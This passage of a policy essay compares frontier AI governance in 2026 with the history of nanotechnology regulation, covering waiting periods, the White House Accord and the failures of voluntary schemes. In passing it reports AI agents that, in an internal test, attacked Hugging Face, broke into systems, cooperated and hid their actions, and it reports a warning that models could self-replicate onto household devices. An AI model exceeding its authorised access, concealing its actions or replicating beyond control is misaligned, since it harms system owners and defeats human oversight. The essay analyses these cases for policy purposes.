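Under the second principle, the government could block a model's training, its use inside the company, or its release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei wanted a defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgments, because the science of measuring these risks is still poor.

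The power to stop internal use matters because a company can do dangerous things with a model it has never released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late.

Amodei also wanted companies to remain liable in court for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had complied with the new law, and he wanted states to be able to pass stricter rules in most areas. These two conditions make his proposal harder to dismiss as a leading company's attempt to write itself a lenient law. Karpf had complained in September that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself and that his proposals all benefited Anthropic. In November Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that didn't go along with the others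 could endanger the public. The failure of voluntary reporting on nanomaterials is a milder example of the same problem.

Congress is far from certain to pass such a law. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed. Supporters would then need two-thirds of each house to override the veto. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might cooperate because they had seen in the midterm elections that voters were unhappy about AI.

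### How much time a waiting period would gain

Anthropic adopted a short version of the fourth principle as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

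A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research twice as fast. In a 60-day wait, the company does work it could have finished in 30 days with the new model, so it loses 30 days. If the new model makes research only 10% faster, the company loses between five and six days. These losses add up. If four successive models each doubled the speed of research, the company would lose 120 days in total.

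More detailed estimates are of a similar size.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | The same two milestones | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks | Lifland |
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
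| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |

The last two rows come from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). They used a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so the two sets of estimates don't confirm each other. Lifland stresses that his own figures are very uncertain, and he assumed the longer wait would apply to every small improvement from January 2027.

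Even so, all of these estimates fall far short of the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. A company and its critics can judge a six-week delay very differently. Anthropic could lose its place in the race, yet the delay barely changes when dangerous AI arrives, because research continues at Anthropic and everywhere else. To gain a year, an agency would have to use its power to lengthen the wait considerably, or the law would need much stricter limits under the fifth principle.

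The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks such small steps are inadequate. He compared Amodei's September plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he ought to stop. After the 14-day promise, Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that his comparison should have used 85 instead of 50. The comparison is apt if more research cannot reveal where the edge is. Amodei thinks it can, and that the most useful research needs the newest models. Lifland sees some value in using the 14 days to practise the technique before a longer wait becomes necessary.

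### What governments agreed to

The national leaders who called for control of frontier AI in September wanted mandatory testing and possibly an international body to verify compliance. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted leaders and ministers from 21 countries in the version that the Dutch government released on 22 September. They mentioned recent cases of AI systems escaping safety tests and gaining unauthorised access to real systems, so incidents like the attack on Hugging Face had clearly influenced them. But the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. The signatories can pass laws about models sold in their own countries, but most have little control over where companies train the models.

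A week later, on 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence".) SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

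On 3 December the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines with the administration's AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

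Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Each company also hires its own auditor, the arrangement that worried Karpf. According to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, there is no penalty for missing a date. The accord could become more important if the government gives it legal force, which Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering.

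On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a wider agreement, which he called the "Manchester Compact". His office said it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. But its members act by consensus and their declarations are not legally binding, and Trump had rejected international governance of AI only two months earlier. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, so the law may have to wait for the slower international process.

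| Measure | Is it binding? | Who checks? | What does a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | No law requires them | METR at both companies, and three other organisations at OpenAI | Bad publicity, if the evaluators can report it |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | The embedded evaluators could | Bad publicity |
| Amodei's proposed law | It would be | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | The government could block the model, and people harmed could sue |
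| National leaders' call | No | Nobody yet | Nothing |
| White House Accord | No | Auditors hired by the companies, and their boards | No set penalty |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet negotiated | Independent checkers, if governments agree | Not yet decided |

### Huang's case against slowing down

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagrees that slower progress is safer. On the *No Priors* podcast in January 2026, he argued that constant warnings of catastrophe discourage the investment that makes AI safer and more useful. He also thought that executives who ask governments for more regulation have a conflict of interest.

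Huang also has a conflict of interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave idle, but the argument still deserves an answer. Companies have often made AI more reliable by making it more capable, and a model that understands instructions better makes fewer careless mistakes. Product revenue also funds safety research. If a slowdown cut safety spending as much as other spending, it would waste the time it gained.

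The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against relying on this. The agents understood that they were going beyond their tasks, and greater skill made them better at cooperating, breaking into systems and hiding what they had done. More investment might fix that, but only if companies spend it on the problem before they train the next model. Nvidia could sign the White House Accord without contradicting Huang, because the companies promised to monitor and audit their models but did not promise to build them more slowly.

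## Where the comparison between nanotechnology and AI holds and where it fails

Scholars were comparing AI with nanotechnology and other new technologies well before AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Most asked how to govern a technology, and few considered whether to stop one.

### What earlier comparisons found

Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley, who study innovation, gave the most favourable account of nanotechnology. Writing in The Conversation in October 2023, they argued that the field had avoided a damaging backlash because its supporters brought in many outsiders early. At first this had looked unlikely, as campaigners objected, crowds protested, and environmental extremists ran a bombing campaign against researchers. Maynard, who co-chaired a federal working group on health and environmental risks, compared the work to whack-a-mole because every solution seemed to produce a new problem.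 But officials, companies, researchers and activists formed partnerships and worked on common standards, and Congress wrote broad participation into its 2003 nanotechnology Act. They found AI much more exclusive, with the White House consulting the heads of AI companies and the Senate hearing mainly from technical experts.

Their complaint about AI still looked fair three years later. The White House Accord was an agreement between President Trump and six companies, and the civil society groups that demanded a moratorium the same day had no part in it. Their explanation of nanotechnology's success is harder to confirm. Most nanomaterials have caused no known injury, so the field might have prospered with less consultation. Maynard was also judging a process he had helped to run.

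Bosso gave policymakers less credit. American regulators applied laws from the 1970s to nanomaterials. The Toxic Substances Control Act had let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without systematic testing, and after a court defeat over asbestos in 1991, EPA stopped trying to use the law to take substances off the market. Congress amended the law in 2016. Bosso expected deeper reform only after a crisis of public faith, like the ones that followed the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the outbreaks of mad cow disease in Europe. He thought the federal money had left behind a loose network of experts outside industry and government who knew how to study a technology's effects, and he considered this a modest but useful result.

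The attack on Hugging Face was a small test of Bosso's view. It helped persuade national leaders to call for mandatory testing, but by early December Congress had not passed the kind of law Amodei wanted. The attack may have done too little damage to count as a crisis, or Congress may have needed more than five months.

Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021), in *Good governance as a response to discontents?*, read 49 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2018 and found disagreement about whether earlier technologies were any guide to AI. A European Parliament document claimed that AI would change society too much for the internet or mobile phones to serve as a starting point. Ulnicane and colleagues thought many of the concerns were familiar. They also noticed a double standard, in that the documents often warned that regulation might stifle innovation or come before anyone understood the technology,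 but hardly ever raised these doubts about voluntary codes of ethics.

Like Maynard and Dudley, Ulnicane and colleagues wanted more people involved, but they warned that companies are better organised and funded than the public and can capture the forums meant to include everyone. Inviting more people to these forums therefore does not give them much influence over what happens afterwards.

### Comparing the technologies feature by feature

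Vermeer (2024) used a more careful method in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND. He compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering on four characteristics: whether the technology posed serious risks, had both civilian and military uses, was hard for newcomers to develop, and depended on physical things that governments could control. He found no perfect match for AI, but thought each case could guide policy for some kinds of AI. For example, international controls like those on nuclear technology might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on special hardware.

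On these four characteristics, molecular manufacturing as Drexler imagined it comes closest to encryption. It would be dangerous, useful to both armies and civilians, eventually easy to develop, and hard to control physically. Vermeer was especially wary of encryption as a precedent because the American government had failed to stop the spread of cryptographic software. Training a frontier AI model is more like nuclear technology, since it takes thousands of scarce chips, but the finished model is more like encryption once anyone can download it. Drexler's pessimism about inspection therefore applies better to downloaded models than to training.

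The table below separates molecular manufacturing from nanomaterials, because frontier AI resembles each of them in different ways.

| | Molecular manufacturing, 2000–2010 | Nanomaterials, 2000–2010 | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the dangerous capability exist? | No | Yes, for some materials, though nobody knew how dangerous they were | Partly: AI agents have broken into computer systems, but nobody has built a superintelligence |
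| How many can build it? | Nobody | Many companies, including small ones | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, though many people can run released models |
| How much money is at stake? | Little | $1.7 billion of federal research in 2010, plus products on sale | Nearly $1 trillion for one developer alone |
| Are there physical chokepoints? | None that anyone found | None shared by all the materials | Specialised chips from a few manufacturers |
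| Can outsiders check compliance? | Probably not | Yes, if they can inspect factories and test samples | Probably for large training runs; hardly at all for small projects and copied models |
| Does more time bring more safety? | A little, from design work and simulations | Yes, from toxicity tests | Probably, but experts disagree about how much |

The dangers have also become more alike. *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap* (Torres, 2026) quotes an October 2026 warning from Anthropic that small AI models might be months away from copying themselves onto household devices such as smart ovens. Anthropic thought such a replicator would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. Ralph Merkle had designed his broadcast architecture to provide such a point. Although a software replicator doesn't need to digest wood or insects, it needs computers that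 other people own and can unplug or repair.

AI involves far more money than nanotechnology did. Anthropic's reported valuation in 2026 was more than 45 times what Congress gave the whole National Nanotechnology Initiative in its first 15 years. A company's valuation is not research spending, but it gives an idea of how much investors could lose if governments halted the work.

Chips make AI easier to control than assemblers would have been, but they are less useful to inspectors than uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies, notes that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that once somebody releases a trained model, others can copy it without repeating the training that required the chips.

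The last row of the table matters most for a pause. With extra time in 2003, toxicologists could have tested nanotubes, but engineers would have learned much less about assemblers, because none existed. AI researchers, as Amodei argued, now have misbehaving models to study. A temporary halt would therefore be more useful for AI than it would have been for molecular manufacturing, if researchers use the time well and the models they study resemble the more dangerous ones to come.

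### Broad relinquishment finds no sponsor

No government or major funder adopted Bill Joy's proposal of relinquishment, and none had adopted a halt to frontier AI by December 2026. Even people who fear AI keep building it. In *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, Gilman (2026) describes the reaction when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Samuel Marks, who still worked there, replied that the people closest to the technology were the most alarmed but kept building it because of competition.

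The recombinant DNA moratorium of the 1970s is the best counterexample. Vermeer quotes the biochemist Paul Berg, who recalled that academic and industrial laboratories "universally observed" it. Five Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar meeting and joined the consensus on how to resume the experiments. But the moratorium covered only certain experiments for a limited time, whereas Joy asked people to give up dangerous knowledge indefinitely.

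Later events in genetics also show how fragile such restraint can be. From 2015, scientists called for a moratorium on heritable genetic changes to human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had broken his country's rules by creating the first gene-edited babies, and he was later sentenced to three years in prison. Other researchers had known about his work but had not stopped him. When scientists then called for a new moratorium, many leading researchers opposed it.

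Joy cited the 1946 plan for international control of nuclear work, which was as broad as his own proposal. The United States backed the plan while it was still the only country with the bomb. According to Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A country can therefore back a broad halt, at least for a few years after a great shock, but it also has to persuade its rivals that the terms are fair. Amodei's plan to slow down while keeping China behind faces the same objection.

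Competition explains why AI companies keep developing AI, but it hardly affected the fate of Bill Joy's proposal to relinquish nanotechnology. Governments had no molecular assemblers to give up, so the nanotechnology debates teach little about how competition affects a pause.

### Companies under-use voluntary schemes

The evidence for this lesson is better because it comes from nanomaterials, which companies were selling. British and American regulators asked companies for information, but most companies sent nothing. Bosso notes that voluntary programmes may be the easiest kind of oversight to set up, but they suffer from free riders and work best when companies expect regulation if they refuse.

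AI developers have been more willing to join in, as we might expect. The industry is small and famous, so the public would notice if a leading company refused. Having fewer companies also weakens the incentive to free-ride. In the earlier example, a company spent £5,000 on a report and got back only £200, because 100 companies shared the benefit. With six companies, it would get back about £3,300. With three, it would get back nearly £6,700, more than the report cost, so reporting would pay even if the others did nothing.

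High participation does not prove that a scheme works, however. Ulnicane and colleagues cite researchers who argue that technology companies use ethics codes to give governments a reason not to regulate them. A company can join such a scheme while giving up very little, as the terms of the White House Accord show. The British nanomaterials scheme asked for information that companies considered valuable, and they withheld it. For AI, what a company had to reveal or give up is therefore a more useful measure than how many joined. By that measure, Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators whose reports it cannot veto is a more serious commitment than its signature on the accord.

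### Present harms crowd out distant ones

American officials concentrated on the toxicity of existing nanomaterials and paid little attention to replicators. Many critics of AI policy complain of the opposite, that distant dangers get too much attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites a 2023 *Guardian* article whose headline called AI doomsday warnings a distraction from the danger the technology already poses. Drexler had made a similar complaint about grey goo, which he thought distracted people from strategic competition, another long-term danger. A vivid story about the distant future can draw attention away from less dramatic problems, both present and future.

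Even the existing risks of nanomaterials did not always get much attention. In 2010 *Aol News* published an investigation claiming that nanoparticles could cause disease and death. The public barely noticed, according to Bosso, but federal officials quickly replied that the risk was "essentially theoretical" and should be weighed against jobs and growth. Sceptics had dismissed assemblers in much the same way. Officials may neglect any harm that has not yet been demonstrated, even if the product is already on sale.

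This version of the lesson fits AI better. Since July 2026, people who worry about losing control of AI have been able to point to a real attack, and several national leaders have done so. Much of the work on present and future harms also overlaps. A rule requiring companies to report serious incidents helps a hospital that suffers a cyberattack this year, and may give warning of something worse. In nanotechnology, research on assemblers and research on sunscreen had no such overlap, so they competed for money and attention.

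### A dispute over feasibility can end the debate

Richard Smalley's argument that assemblers were impossible helped remove them from official policy, although the National Research Council later found that nobody could predict what such machines might achieve. The debate produced little guidance on what to do if assemblers were possible.

One could defend this result as a good one, because governments cannot prepare for every imagined machine and it is sensible to ask first whether a machine is feasible. So far nobody has needed a defence against assemblers. But officials could also have funded the small experiments that the Council suggested.

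*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Stuart Russell's apt comparison of people who would rather not prepare to someone driving towards a cliff while insisting that "we're bound to run out of gas". Molecular manufacturing did stall, or never had much potential to begin with, so the dangers people feared from it did not arrive, but they had not known beforehand that they would be safe.

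A dispute over feasibility is less likely to end the debate about AI than the one about nanotechnology, because AI companies keep settling parts of the dispute by releasing new products. In 2024 Vermeer could fairly write that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour of those for nuclear war. Two years later, METR's investigators described how about 700 agents had organised an attack. Their account did not settle whether a superintelligence would destroy humanity, and people can still use the remaining doubt as a reason to do nothing.

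Arguments over definitions can also cause delay. One expert panel quoted by Ulnicane and colleagues thought it would be misguided to regulate AI in general because nobody had defined it clearly. The committee writing international nanotechnology standards also had trouble defining nanotechnology. Limits on computation are a crude way to regulate AI without having to define it.

### Failed warnings discredit later ones

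Some writers now use grey goo as a reason to ignore warnings about AI. In *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026), a column for the Irish technology site TechCentral.ie, Marie Boran lists grey goo alongside "Frankenfoods" and early fears of computers. She predicts that in 30 years someone will write a column about the "Great AI Panic" of the 2020s.

Boran argues that the scarier a name is, the less anyone checks the calculations behind it. Grey goo is a poor example of this, because Freitas checked the calculations in detail. He, Phoenix and Drexler took the danger seriously and did much of the work that made an accident look unlikely. Boran does acknowledge that AI differs from nanotechnology in one important way, because the loudest warnings about AI now come from the people building it.

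Politicians paid attention to Coxon's resignation despite two decades of failed predictions about nanotechnology, which suggests that those failures had not destroyed the credibility of later warnings. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball found it odd that a junior researcher had set off a frenzied public debate and a political scramble by repeating what others had been saying for years. Ball thinks the AI industry has trained people to accept its story about its power. People may instead have judged the warning by what they had recently seen AI do.

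A predicted danger may also never appear because people act on the warning. Vermeer recalls that President Kennedy feared 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever built or acquired them, partly because governments worked hard to prevent their spread, so his forecast was not a false alarm. Precautions can't explain why grey goo never appeared, since the Foresight Guidelines restrained no working replicator and nobody built an active shield.

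### Learning from a technology that never arrived

All five lessons share the problem that molecular manufacturing proved very hard to build, so nobody had to give up a working assembler, obey a halt while a rival raced ahead, or catch a country that cheated. Joy was asking governments to relinquish something they were not pursuing. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World*, which opposed a ban on nanotechnology research, pointed out that none of the government-funded research of the time was going into assemblers.

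The absence of a nanotechnology disaster is weak evidence for or against relinquishment, because if nobody could build an assembler, almost any policy would have avoided disaster. It therefore lends little support to opponents of relinquishment, who may say that the world ignored Joy and came to no harm, or to supporters, who may reply that the world in effect relinquished assemblers by not funding them.

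Some invented numbers show how little the outcome proves. Suppose there was only a 2% chance that anyone would build a working assembler by 2026. A pessimist thinks that, once assemblers exist, unrestricted development has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. An optimist puts it at 1%. The chance of getting through to 2026 safely is then:

- **Pessimist:** 1 − (0.02 × 0.50) = 99%
- **Optimist:** 1 − (0.02 × 0.01) = 99.98%

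Both of them expected the safe outcome, so someone who began by giving each a 50% chance of being right should now give the pessimist 49.8%. The safe outcome would have been real evidence about the danger if assemblers had definitely been in use for years without a catastrophe. The pessimist's chance would then have fallen to about 34%.

Neglect may have amounted to relinquishment. Freitas and Merkle thought progress depended more on funding than on technical difficulty. If they were right, a technology that needs a large, coordinated project can stay unbuilt for decades because nobody funds it, which would weaken Kurzweil's claim that progress across many industries would produce it anyway. But the funders mostly doubted that assemblers would work or make money, and there is little evidence that they held back for safety. Frontier AI already works and makes money, so governments cannot expect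 the same indifference from investors.

The debate offers better evidence about how people act while a danger is still hypothetical. Agencies study what they can measure, and developers rarely adopt rules for machines they do not have. Nanomaterials provide evidence about a later stage, when companies had products to protect and regulators had to decide how much to require of them. But nothing in the history of nanotechnology shows whether a country would keep to a halt when breaking it might bring a decisive advantage. Nuclear and biological weapons are better guides to that question, though Hatz warns that they also have limits. The early nuclear era happened only once, and nobody can rerun it with a different policy.

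### Hindsight in choosing the example

People who compare AI with nanotechnology in 2026 already know that assemblers did not arrive, which makes the example attractive to anyone who wants to be reassured. Some of the feared outcomes are also similar. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) mentions a thought experiment in which AI turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories, much as self-replicating nanomachines would turn it into copies of themselves in the grey goo scenario.

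Someone with the opposite view can choose other examples. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) draws on cases in which people failed to detect or act on a new danger. Examples of false alarms make warnings look less credible than examples of missed dangers do, but neither kind of list shows how often warnings turn out to be right. Ulnicane and colleagues found that AI's supporters were similarly selective, citing the internet as a technology that served everyone and leaving out surveillance and the people without access.

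Vermeer reduced this problem somewhat by choosing technologies that differed from each other and that influential people had already proposed as models for AI. Hatz argues that even a poor match can be useful, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Nanotechnology is useful in the same way. Drexler's argument against inspection helps today mainly because it draws attention to the large, visible supply of chips that AI training has and assemblers lacked.

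A fairer sample would consist of dangers that somebody chose before knowing the outcome. Joy's essay comes close. Ball's *Techno-pipe dreams* opens with Joy's call for relinquishment and treats the excitement over nanotechnology as a warning against Silicon Valley's "magical thinking". But Joy named three technologies in 2000. Assemblers and the engineered plague he feared never arrived, while his forecast of intelligent machines has held up much better. Three cases are too few for a forecast, but Joy's record looks much more comforting if we consider only nanotechnology than if we consider all three.
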